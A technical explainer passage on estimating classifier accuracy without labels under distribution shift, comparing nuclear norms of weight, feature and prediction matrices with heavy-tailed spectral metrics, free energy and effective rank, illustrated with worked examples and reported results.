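# The nuclear norm of weights, features and predictions as a predictor of classifier accuracy under distribution shift

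## Estimating accuracy without labels, and the three matrices a nuclear norm can be taken of

The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, which measure how far the matrix stretches space in different directions. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of k classes, and its accuracy is the fraction of inputs it assigns correctly. Machine learning researchers use the nuclear norm to score trained classifiers without using the correct classes, and on many datasets the score rises and falls with accuracy.

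Measuring a classifier's accuracy requires labels, the true classes, which people usually have to supply by hand. Developers test the classifier on labelled data held back from training, and the result is a fair guide to its accuracy on new data of the same kind but a poor one once the data change. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of autonomous driving, where a model has to work at night, in rain and in unusual traffic, and labelling data from every such condition costs too much. Developers still have to estimate how accurate the model will be in the conditions for which they have no labels.

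The strong published results use the nuclear norm of the matrix of a classifier's predictions on the unlabelled test data. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) proposed this score in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* and found that it had a nearly linear relationship with accuracy for each of their image classifiers. Descriptions of the idea sometimes use the network's weights instead, but that is a separate proposal with far weaker evidence.

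### What unlabelled data can settle

The training inputs and labels are drawn from the source distribution p_S, and the test data from the target distribution p_T. Distribution shift means that the two distributions differ. Deng and colleagues take a trained classifier and n unlabelled inputs from p_T, and look for a quantity that correlates strongly with the classifier's accuracy on those inputs. The target data contain the same k classes as the source data. *MANO* (2024), which presents a later method based on a different norm of the outputs, adds the condition that the training data are also unavailable, as is usual for someone who has downloaded a finished model.

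No method can reliably estimate accuracy without labels under every possible shift. The same unlabelled images could be labelled in two ways, one that makes the classifier mostly right and one that makes it mostly wrong. Any score computed from only the images and the classifier is the same in both cases, so an accuracy estimate based on it must be badly off in at least one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a similar proof for the related problem of assigning each input a set of candidate classes that includes the true one at a guaranteed rate. More unlabelled data do not help, because they only provide information about the distribution of the inputs. Guarantees are still possible under an assumption that relates the target distribution to the source, and the common assumptions correspond to kinds of shift.

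Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation of label to input stays the same. The standard example is ImageNet-C, which applies 19 types of corruption, such as blur and altered contrast, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Each corruption is applied at five strengths, which gives 95 test sets. The labels stay the same because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this constant relation as the common assumption of methods that estimate performance without labels. Importance weighting, one of the older methods, relies on it to estimate accuracy on new data from labelled reference data. It weights each reference example by how much more common such inputs are in the new data, then computes the accuracy with those weights. It cannot account for new inputs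 that resemble nothing in the reference data.

Label shift is a change in the proportions of the classes, while the inputs within each class look as they did before. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on chest X-rays of which one in ten shows pneumonia, and then uses it during an epidemic, when half show it. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray.

Subpopulation shift occurs when the test data come mostly from a group that was rare in training, often one for which a misleading cue learned in training fails. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of label-free scores, uses CelebA, a collection of face photographs, for the task of telling blond hair from other hair. In the training data, the blond people are mostly women and the black-haired people mostly men, while the test group consists of blond men. Models trained in the ordinary way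 use sex as a cue for hair colour, so they tend to classify these men as not blond, with high confidence. Such confident mistakes cause problems for any score computed from a classifier's outputs.

Real shifts can mix all of these. Deng and colleagues assume covariate shift, and they note that their score also relies on there being no strong label shift.

### The nuclear norm and its relatives

A 2×2 matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's two half-axes. The singular values of a matrix A are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, the transpose of A multiplied by A. If A has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), then AᵀA has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), with eigenvalues 45 and 5. The singular values are √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24, and the nuclear norm, written ||A||_*, is their sum, about 8.94.

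Three other common measures come from the same singular values. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The spectral norm is the largest one. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so computing it doesn't require finding the singular values. The table lists A between two matrices with the same Frobenius norm.

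| Rows of the matrix | Singular values | Rank | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) and (0, 0) | 7.07 and 0 | 1 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| (3, 0) and (4, 5) | 6.71 and 2.24 | 2 | 6.71 | 7.07 | 8.94 |
| (5, 0) and (0, 5) | 5 and 5 | 2 | 5 | 7.07 | 10 |

The Frobenius norm depends only on the overall size of the entries, so it is the same for all of these matrices. The spectral norm falls from the top row of the table to the bottom because it measures only the strongest direction. The nuclear norm rises as the same total size spreads more evenly over the two directions. If d is the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns, the nuclear norm is at least the Frobenius norm and at most √d times as large. The first matrix in the table is at the lower limit, 7.07, and the last is at the upper limit, √2 × 7.07 = 10.

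Rank also counts directions, but crudely. Changing the last entry of the first matrix from 0 to 0.01 raises the rank from 1 to 2, but raises the nuclear norm only from 7.07 to 7.08. On the set of matrices whose spectral norm is at most 1, the nuclear norm is the convex envelope of the rank, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds it. Optimisation problems often use the nuclear norm in place of the rank because convex functions are much easier to minimise than counts.

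### Weights, features and predictions

All of this applies to any matrix, and a neural network contains several. *MANO* splits a classifier into two parts. The first, the feature extractor, turns an input into a list of q numbers, its features. The second multiplies the features by a weight matrix W with q rows and k columns, which gives one number per class. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the sum of all k exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest result.

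If a network has 512 features and 10 classes, the weight matrix of its last layer is 512 × 10. The earlier layers have their own weight matrices. For 10,000 test images, the feature matrix is 10,000 × 512, with one row of features per image. The prediction matrix P is 10,000 × 10, and each row holds the softmax outputs for one image, which add up to one.

A network's weight matrices are fixed after training, so their nuclear norm is the same whether the network receives clear photographs or foggy ones. The norm therefore cannot show which of the two the network classifies less accurately. At most, it could help compare one network with another. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (Bae, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) attempts that comparison with other statistics of the weights' singular values, while *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) disputes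 that a prominent family of weight-only metrics is at all related to performance.

The feature matrix depends on the test data. *Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2023) uses its nuclear norm for a different purpose than estimating accuracy. It proposes reducing the norm during training so that the network relies on fewer directions and copes better with unfamiliar data. For the prediction matrix, a high norm is a sign of higher accuracy, so applying the rule for one matrix to the other gets the direction wrong.

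The prediction matrix also changes with the test data. One practical advantage over the other two is that its width is the number of classes, so networks with entirely different internals produce matrices of the same shape on the same images. Computing it requires the full softmax outputs, which some commercial services withhold, but not the weights or the training data.

### Two tasks and two measures of success

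A score of this kind can serve two purposes, which researchers often conflate. It can track one model across many test sets to show where the model does well and where it fails, or it can rank many models on one test set to help choose among them. Deng and colleagues, in their 2025 extension of the original work, call the first use dataset-centric evaluation and the second model-centric evaluation.

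Both tasks come up in practice. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) covers the first, estimating a radar detector's current error rate as its surroundings change. The better of the two estimators tested stayed mostly within 0.1 of the true rate. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) covers the second, choosing among six models for reading chest X-rays at a new hospital before it has labels. Neither study relies on the nuclear norm.

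Researchers judge a score by comparing it with true accuracies on labeled data, mostly using two statistics. The first, R² (the coefficient of determination), measures how well the best-fitting straight line predicts accuracy from the score. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the line's summed squared errors to the summed squared deviations of the accuracies from their mean. R² is 1 if the line fits perfectly and 0 if it predicts no better than always guessing the mean.

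Spearman's ρ compares orderings and ignores the distances between values. Each of the n cases is ranked once by score and once by accuracy, and d is the difference between its two ranks. If there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), which is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones. The X-ray study reports values up to 0.943, which is the ρ for six models when the score swaps one pair of neighbours and orders the rest correctly.

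The two statistics can disagree, and Yu and colleagues show three cases from their own data. In one, R² was 0.912 but ρ was only 0.475, because a few models with very low accuracy largely determined the fitted line and the others were poorly ordered. In another, R² was 0.881 and ρ was −0.911, because the points lay near a line that sloped the wrong way, and R² does not depend on the direction of the slope. In the third, R² was 0.475 and ρ was 0.793, because the relation was roughly monotonic but curved. R² also depends on the scale of the axes. Deng and colleagues stretch both axes near 0 and 1 before computing correlations, which can change a linear fit but does not change ρ. Neither statistic measures error in percentage points.

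High values on the first task do not imply high values on the second. In an invented example, two models, A and B, get a score on each of four test sets of increasing difficulty.

| Test set | Score of A | Accuracy of A | Score of B | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 80% | 0.84 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 70% | 0.74 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 60% | 0.64 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.54 | 54% |

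For either model alone, the score predicts accuracy perfectly (R² = 1 and ρ = 1), because A's accuracy is always its score minus 0.10 and B's accuracy equals its score. The two models follow different lines, so a score of 0.80 means 70% accuracy for A but 80% for B. On all four test sets, A has the higher score and the lower accuracy, so ρ between the two models is −1 on each set, and choosing the model with the higher score always gives the worse one. Pooling the eight points hides this failure, giving a ρ of 0.905 and an R² of about 0.82, because the differences in difficulty between the test sets are much larger than the difference between the models.

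Which points a correlation is computed from matters as much as its size. The 2023 nuclear norm correlations were each computed for a single model. Yu and colleagues observe that some earlier studies computed correlations only within a single architecture (a network's design, as opposed to its learned weights) and mostly got values above 0.95. Their benchmark of 1,444 trained models mixes architectures because people choosing a model usually have several designs available.

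The opposite failure also occurs. *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (2022) introduces a measure of how stable a model's predicted class remains under small changes to the input. Yu and colleagues count it among the four better scores for ranking models on one test set, but it correlated poorly with accuracy in the 2022 experiments that followed a single model across several domains. The paper hypothesizes that different regions of the input space may have different ideal levels of stability. If so, scores are comparable between models on the same test set because the ideal level is the same, but one model's scores on two test sets may not be comparable.

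## What the weight matrices can and cannot tell

A network's weights are the same on every test set, so a norm of the weights can at most rank different models, and that ranking stays the same under a shift. If model A is more accurate on clear photographs and model B on foggy ones, a weight norm ranks the same model first on both test sets and is wrong on one of them. The advantage of a weight norm is that anyone who downloads the model can compute it without any data.

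Weights do contain information about accuracy. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) describes predictors that use simple statistics of a network's weights to rank networks by accuracy, with an R² above 0.98. The paper comes with a collection of 120,000 convolutional networks trained on four datasets. It also reports that such predictors could rank networks trained on a dataset that wasn't used to fit the predictors. But the predictors learned from many networks of known accuracy which statistics matter and whether higher values indicate higher or lower accuracy. The nuclear norm is a single fixed statistic, so theory or separate tests have to establish whether a higher value indicates higher or lower accuracy.

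### Why a small nuclear norm might go with good generalisation

Generalisation is a model's performance on new data from the same distribution as its training data. For a given Frobenius norm, a weight matrix with a small nuclear norm has a few strong directions and many weak ones, so it is close to a low-rank matrix. Low-rank matrices have fewer free parameters. A 512 × 512 matrix has 262,144 entries, but 10,140 numbers are enough to specify one of rank 10. A network with fewer free parameters has less capacity to memorise chance patterns in its training set.

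Ordinary training can also favour a small nuclear norm without an explicit penalty on it. Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss. For a single matrix, that sum is the squared Frobenius norm. But if two matrices A and B follow each other with nothing nonlinear between them, the network uses only their product W = AB. For a given W, the smallest possible value of ½(||A||_F² + ||B||_F²) is the nuclear norm ||W||_*.

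To prove this, let W = UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of W, where Σ has the singular values on its diagonal and U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1. If A = UΣ^½ and B = Σ^½Vᵀ, each factor's squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the singular values, so the average of the two is ||W||_*. No other pair with product W has a smaller average, because ||AB||_* is at most ||A||_F ||B||_F, which is at most the average of the two squares. For example, if W has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, two diagonal factors with entries 2 and 1 give an average of ½(5 + 5) = 5, the nuclear norm of W. Using W and the identity matrix as the factors gives ½(17 + 2) = 9.5.

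In the standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the query and key matrices of an attention layer form such a pair. The identity does not hold for most layers of an image classifier, because they have a nonlinear step between them. Weight decay also complicates any comparison of norms, because developers choose its strength. One network may have smaller norms than another because it was trained with stronger weight decay rather than because it learned better.

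A third argument comes from norm-based bounds, which are theorems that limit how far the error on new data can exceed the training error. The limit grows with the norms of the weight matrices and shrinks with the number of training examples. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, describe the usual measure of complexity as a product over the layers, ||W₁|| × ||W₂|| × … × ||W_L||, and consider the resulting bounds far too loose for direct use. In a 19-layer network where every norm is 10, the product is 10¹⁹. Dividing it by the square root of the number of training images, which is about 1,130 for ImageNet, leaves about 9 × 10¹⁵, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

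A loose bound can still rank networks correctly, so researchers test whether the norms themselves do. The results depend on which networks they compare. In 2020 Dziugaite and colleagues argued that averaging over many trained networks can hide the settings in which a measure fails, and that researchers should judge a measure by its performance across settings, including the one where it does worst. The standard bounds also assume that new data come from the training distribution, so even a tight bound guarantees nothing about a shifted test set.

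### The heavy-tailed metrics and the nuclear norm

The best-known metrics that need no data come from Charles Martin, Michael Mahoney and their collaborators, who study the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of the singular values of W. In an untrained layer with random weights, a histogram of these eigenvalues has a predictable shape with a sharp upper edge. Training usually gives it a long tail of large eigenvalues. Martin and Mahoney fit a power law to this tail, in which the density of eigenvalues at λ is proportional to λ^−α. A tenfold increase in λ cuts the density by a factor of 100 if α is 2 and 10,000 if α is 4, so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

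Under their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization, a heavy tail is a sign that training has built up correlations between the weights at many scales, and layers with a smaller α should generalise better. The idea comes from statistical physics, where strongly correlated systems show similar power laws. The theory's proponents acknowledge that the mechanism in neural networks is still an open question.

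This prediction appears to conflict with the norm-based bounds. A smaller α often means larger eigenvalues and so a larger norm, which loosens the bounds. Martin and Mahoney combine α with each layer's largest eigenvalue, λ_max, in a metric they later called weighted alpha, the average of α log λ_max over all layers. They derive an approximate relation between this metric and the logarithm of the squared Frobenius norm only for extremely heavy tails, and rely on experiments for the general case.

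The α-norm in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) is the measure most similar to the nuclear norm. It is the sum of λ^α over all eigenvalues λ of a layer's WᵀW, with α fitted to that layer. At α = 1/2, each term is a singular value of W, so the sum is the nuclear norm. The fitted α is never close to 1/2, however, and nearly all values lie between 1.5 and 5. Because of this difference, the two norms can rank matrices in opposite orders, as the three matrices with equal Frobenius norms from the previous section illustrate.

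| Singular values | Eigenvalues of WᵀW | α = 1/2 (nuclear norm) | α = 1 (squared Frobenius norm) | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.07 and 0 | 50 and 0 | 7.07 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 6.71 and 2.24 | 45 and 5 | 8.94 | 50 | 2,050 |
| 5 and 5 | 25 and 25 | 10 | 50 | 1,250 |

When the sum of the squared singular values is fixed, spreading it more evenly raises the nuclear norm but lowers the α-norm for any α above 1. The two measures therefore rise and fall together across networks that differ mainly in the overall size of their weights, but give opposite rankings when the networks differ mainly in how evenly their singular values are spread. So the α-norm's success as a predictor is not evidence that the nuclear norm would also succeed.

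### Evidence from families of similar models

Martin and colleagues downloaded hundreds of public models rather than training their own, computed four metrics from the weights, and compared these with the accuracies that others had reported. For each network they averaged the logarithm of the norm over the layers. Their main image comparisons cover four series of ImageNet classifiers. The models in each series share a basic design and differ mostly in depth or width. The table gives R² between each metric and the reported error.

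| Series | Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha | α-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, second collection | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In all four series, smaller values went with higher accuracy. The correlations are high, but most of the series are very short. A score unrelated to accuracy would have a 1 in 24 chance of putting four DenseNets in the predicted order. Depth may also explain some of the correlation. The accuracies that Martin and Mahoney list for the plain VGG networks are 69.0%, 69.7%, 71.6% and 72.1% for 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers, so a weight metric could rank them perfectly just by tracking depth. The 19 ResNets are better evidence because they vary in more than depth. Among them, the two metrics that use α did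 better than the plain norms.

The results do not carry over from one family to another. A lower weighted alpha is supposed to indicate a better model, but in the 2019 data a CondenseNet with 73.8% accuracy has a value of −1.83, while a ResNet with 79.3% has −1.74. The rule also fails within some families. Among three FDMobileNet models, weighted alpha rose from 6.40 to 7.10 as accuracy rose from 44% to 65%, and seven MeNet models showed no pattern. Martin and colleagues advise caution in comparing very different architectures, because the typical values of α and how they change from layer to layer depend on the design.

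The metrics fail in a different way on poorly trained models. Martin and colleagues compared OpenAI's original GPT with GPT2-small, which has the same number of layers but was trained on more and better text. All four metrics were lower for GPT, the worse model. Its average log α-norm was 7.28, against 9.87 for GPT2-small, so choosing the model with the smaller value would select the wrong one. Martin and colleagues attribute this to "scale collapse", in which some layers of a poorly trained network have abnormally small norms. The exponent α did distinguish the two models, because it was unusually large in many of GPT's layers. This supports using the shape of the spectrum to detect bad training, but it is evidence against using any norm that depends on the size of the weights, including the nuclear norm.

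Among the better-trained GPT2 models, the metrics mostly fell with size, as the theory predicts. The average log α-norm was 10.01 for the medium model, 7.94 for the large one and 7.51 for the largest. But in a later test, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that the Frobenius norm's relation to quality had the opposite sign in language models from the one in image classifiers.

### A free energy from the last layer

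In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, including Mahoney (2026), try to give these metrics a statistical foundation. They treat a network as a feature extractor followed by a last weight matrix W, and calculate the probability of the training labels given the features, averaged over last layers drawn from a bell-shaped prior distribution. Features are better by this standard when many plausible last layers fit the labels. The free energy is the negative logarithm of this probability, so lower is better.

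Computing it would normally require the training data. To avoid that, Wilson and colleagues assume that the network fits its training labels exactly, and that W is the smallest matrix that achieves this fit with the given features. The remaining terms that involve the data are then the same for every model with the same training set, and dropping them leaves

F = (c/2m) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) log det(WᵀW) + ½ log(2π/c).

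Here m is the number of outputs, Tr is the sum of the eigenvalues, det is their product, and c (λ in the original formula) sets the width of the prior. The first term grows with the size of the weights, and the second falls as the product of the eigenvalues grows. To compare trained image classifiers, Wilson and colleagues set c to m/Tr(WᵀW), the value that minimises F. The formula then reduces to a constant plus ½ log(M/G), where M is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues and G is their geometric mean, the mth root of their product.

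The same three matrices serve as an example. If the eigenvalues are 25 and 25, M and G are both 25, and the logarithm is zero, its lowest possible value. If they are 45 and 5, M is 25 and G is 15, which adds 0.26 to F. If they are 50 and 0, G is zero and F is infinite. A low free energy therefore means an even spectrum, and in this example the matrix with the lowest free energy has the highest nuclear norm. If F does predict accuracy, then among last layers with the same Frobenius norm, a high nuclear norm rather than a low one may indicate higher accuracy. This is only an inference from the formula, since Wilson and colleagues do not include the nuclear norm among the six other metrics they compare with theirs.

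Their main test covers image classifiers from torchvision, a public library of trained models. The table gives Spearman's ρ with top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images whose true class is among the model's five most likely classes. A negative value means a lower score goes with higher accuracy, as the theories predict.

| Models | Free energy | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | α-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
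| ResNet, VGG and DenseNet, older weights | 0.48 | −0.88 | −0.89 | −0.87 |
| Current weights, without the two groups below | −0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Models with dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.42 | −0.66 | −0.42 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.31 | 0.03 |

The norms followed accuracy closely on the older weights that Martin and colleagues had used, but the relationship reversed on the current weights. The second row includes more architectures than the first, but the change also appears within the ResNets, where ρ for the Frobenius norm went from −1.00 to 0.50. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the weights are now in some sense over-regularised because developers have tuned them so finely for accuracy. Whatever the cause, a change in training methods can reverse how a norm relates to accuracy, even among networks of the same design.

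The free energy's correlation of −0.71 excludes two large groups for which it failed. Wilson and colleagues suggest reasons for both failures. Dropout, which switches off random features during training, may prevent complex correlations from forming in the last layer, and a vision transformer may not divide cleanly into features and a last matrix. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results. The derivation of the free energy also assumes regression with squared errors, while classifiers usually train with a different loss.

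For language models, the correlations were −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models, an unrelated score would reach a ρ at least as far from zero as −0.66 about one time in six, and as −0.77 about one time in ten. Accuracy in such series also tends to rise with the number of parameters, so a useful metric has to do better than picking the largest model.

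Wilson and colleagues also tracked single networks during training. For ResNet50 on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the free energy F closely followed the test error. But they fixed c using the weights from the epoch (a pass through the training data) with the lowest test error. As the overall size of W changes, F is lowest where the average eigenvalue equals 1/c, so this choice of c itself places the minimum near the best epoch. It also requires the labelled test data that the metric is meant to replace. When they instead computed c from the current weights at every epoch, F correlated very poorly with test error for these networks.

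None of the image experiments involves a shifted test set. Martin and colleagues use reported ImageNet accuracies, and Wilson and colleagues use the ordinary test data of ImageNet and CIFAR. The language tests are less clear-cut, because Pythia was trained on a large collection of text called the Pile and tested on LAMBADA, a separate benchmark in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. However, the study does not measure the size of this change in data or compare accuracy before and after it. These studies do not test whether a weight metric predicts anything about how much accuracy a model loses between, for example, ordinary ImageNet photographs and blurred ones, although the model's rank may well be similar on both.

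### Rescaled and reset layers

Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that metrics of this kind cannot measure quality, because networks that behave the same can have very different values of these metrics. In their simplest case, a network computes W₂·ReLU(W₁x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying W₁ by a positive number b and dividing W₂ by b leaves every output unchanged.

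For example, let W₁ have rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and W₂ rows (5, 0) and (0, 5). For the input (1, 1), the first layer gives (3, 9) and the second gives (15, 45). If we multiply W₁ by b = 10 and divide W₂ by 10, the first layer gives (30, 90) and the second still gives (15, 45).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm of W₁ | 8.94 | 89.4 |
| Nuclear norm of W₂ | 10 | 1 |
| Average of the two norms | 9.47 | 45.2 |
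| Average of their base-10 logarithms | 0.976 | 0.976 |

The norm of either layer can thus take any positive value without affecting the predictions. The average of the two norms also changes with b, as the third row of the table shows, but the average of their logs does not, because one layer gains exactly the log b that the other loses. Mason-Williams and colleagues' claim that averaging over the layers, as Martin's group does, leads to the same conclusion is therefore wrong for the log Frobenius and spectral norms that Martin's group averages. It would also be wrong for an average log nuclear norm.

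Rescaling changes weighted alpha if the layers have different exponents. Multiplying W₁ by 10 and dividing W₂ by 10 multiplies the largest eigenvalue of W₁ᵀW₁ by 100 and divides that of W₂ᵀW₂ by 100, so their base-10 logarithms change by 2 and −2. If α is 2 in the first layer and 4 in the second, weighted alpha changes by ½(2 × 2 − 4 × 2) = −2. In the 2019 data, weighted alpha differs by only about 1 between the least and the most accurate VGG network. Rescaling changes the log α-norm by the same amount as weighted alpha.

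Taking logarithms does not help in networks with batch normalisation, such as ResNets and DenseNets, which use it throughout. Batch normalisation brings a layer's outputs to a standard size, so it cancels almost exactly any positive factor in the weights just before it. Multiplying those weights by 10, without dividing another layer's weights, therefore raises the average log norm but leaves the predictions the same.

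These examples prove that a network's behaviour does not determine its norms, but the norms of ordinary networks need not be arbitrary, because training does not choose b at random. Weight decay, for instance, favours the b that gives both matrices the same Frobenius norm. In the example above, both matrices start with a norm of 7.07, so weight decay would keep b at 1. Networks trained in similar ways could therefore have comparable norms, which fits the finding that the metrics work best within a family and fail when the training methods change.

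Rescaling does not change the exponent α, because multiplying all eigenvalues by the same number leaves the shape of their distribution the same. Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore tested α by replacing whole layers. They trained 100 small six-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits, reaching an average accuracy of 96.8%. Then they either reset one layer to its values from before training or filled it with new random values from the same distribution. Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, while resetting the first lowered it by about 40. Filling any layer with new random values lowered accuracy to chance level. Yet α varied over a similarly wide range in all these cases, and its average correlation with accuracy was −0.05.

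Larger networks gave similar results. Randomizing one of the query-key-value matrices, which prepare the inputs of an attention layer, lowered a vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy from 79.1% to an average of 77.8%. The randomized matrices had an average α of 18, far outside the range of 2 to 6 that the theory associates with good training. In GPT2-Large, the same change lowered accuracy at predicting words from 43.9% to 43.6%. Conversely, some randomized layers had a "good" α in networks that had lost nearly all their accuracy. Other metrics, including the spectral and Frobenius norms, did little better.

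These results are strong evidence against reading α as a measure of how much a single layer contributes. Other researchers have read it that way, for example to decide how much of each layer to delete when compressing a language model. The results do not refute the main claim of Martin and colleagues' heavy-tailed theory, which is that averages over all layers correlate with accuracy among normally trained networks. Developers do not release networks with one random layer, and the correlation can hold among ordinary networks even if it fails for altered ones. Replacing one layer also changes the average only slightly. The vision transformer has about 50 weight matrices with a mean α of 4.3, so raising one matrix's α to 18 raises the mean by less than 0.3.

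In another experiment, closer to the claim about averages, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks on the digits while holding the singular values of every layer fixed, so that α stayed between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20. Accuracy showed no meaningful difference between the three groups, so a good α is not necessary for good accuracy, at least on this easy task. Fixing the singular values did lower accuracy, with the highest-α group reaching 90.2% compared with 96.8% for ordinary training. The experiment shows that α does not cause good generalisation here, but α could still be a useful sign of it.

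Some of these objections do not apply to the free energy. With c = m/Tr(WᵀW), it depends only on the ratio of two averages of the eigenvalues, so multiplying the whole matrix by a constant does not change it. Rescaling the hidden units separately does change it. In the example, all outputs again stay the same if the first row of W₁ is multiplied by 5 and the first column of W₂ is divided by 5, but the eigenvalues of W₂ᵀW₂ go from 25 and 25 to 1 and 25, and F rises by 0.48. Wilson and colleagues can reply that their derivation applies only if W is the smallest matrix that fits the labels, which is generally no longer true after such rescaling.

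Their derivation also does not cover random layers. According to Wilson and colleagues, in the limit the spectrum with the lowest free energy is that of a random matrix, and a trained network's spectrum differs from it only because the network must fit the training data. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, which left nothing to learn, and found that the free energy level did not separate the untrained network from the trained ones. Anyone using the metric must therefore already know that the network fits its training data, which cannot be determined from the weights alone.

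## What the feature matrix on unlabelled data adds

Unlike a network's weights, its features change with the test data. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2023) plots the features of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The training images formed well-separated clusters. On test images with altered contrast, the gaps between the clusters shrank and accuracy fell as the corruption grew stronger.

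In the extreme case, the features collapse into a few clusters or directions, and the last layer can no longer separate the classes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for geospatial data, treats a drop in the number of directions in use as a sign of this collapse. But features can also degrade by scattering. In *HOLE* (2025), a vision transformer's features formed 33 separate clusters on clean CIFAR-10 images and 128 under the strongest noise. The clusters still rarely mixed classes, but accuracy fell as each class split into several small clusters. The number of clusters can therefore rise or fall as accuracy drops.

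### Scale, width and effective rank

Like a weight norm, the raw nuclear norm of a feature matrix can change under rescaling that leaves every prediction the same. It also depends on the width of the layer. If each of 10,000 images has a feature vector of length 1, the nuclear norm can reach 2,263 with 512 features and 4,525 with 2,048. Adding images also raises the norm, and including every image four times doubles it. Raw norms are therefore not comparable between models, and one model's norms are comparable only between test sets of the same size.

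Effective rank removes the dependence on scale. It divides each singular value by the nuclear norm, which gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1, and then takes

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

The result is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero, and d if d singular values are equal and the rest are zero. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to compare networks. Two similar measures use the squared singular values. The participation ratio is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares, and the stable rank is their sum divided by the largest. The participation ratio normally uses centred features, where the average feature vector is subtracted from every row. The table assumes centred features throughout.

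| Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 10 | 2.97 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| 60, 20, 10, 10 | 100 | 2.97 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| 2.5 four times | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.5 eight times | 20 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the top row the shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is 1.09, and e^1.09 is 2.97. Multiplying the spectrum by 10 changes only the nuclear norm. The first and third rows have the same nuclear norm but very different spreads, so the raw norm does not separate size from evenness. The three normalised measures also give different values on uneven spectra, because squaring gives weak directions less weight. Values from studies that use different definitions are therefore not interchangeable.

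None of the three removes the effect of width. The matrices in the last two rows both use every available direction equally, but the wider one scores twice as high. *IdEst* (2026) cites this as a key reason that effective rank is unreliable across architectures. In its comparison, DINOv3's ViT-7B was a clear outlier next to the smaller ViT-L, although their ImageNet accuracies are similar. Dividing by the width would give two full-rank models the same score, but it would score a wide network lower than a narrow one that uses the same number of directions.

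### A training penalty on the feature norm

Shi and colleagues, in *Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization*, call their training method ERM-NU. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss L on the training data. ERM-NU instead minimises

L(a, Φ) + λ ||Φ(X)||_*,

where Φ is the feature extractor, a is the last layer, X is a batch of training images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It adds two lines of code and does not need to know which domain, such as photographs or sketches, each image comes from.

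The argument for the penalty distinguishes invariant features from environmental ones. Invariant features, such as the pattern of windows on a house, depend only on the class. Environmental features, such as the background or the artistic style, also depend on the domain, so their relation to the class can change. Shi and colleagues assume that environmental features are less correlated with the label in the training data. Every extra direction raises the norm, so the penalty should remove the directions that reduce the loss least, which under this assumption are the environmental ones. If the background predicts the label better than the object does, the penalty could remove the object's features instead.

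The first test of ERM-NU used artificial data with two classes and two features. The sign of one feature always matched the class, while the sign of the other matched it in 70% of training examples and 30% of test examples. Ordinary training reached 76% accuracy on the test data, and ERM-NU reached 94%.

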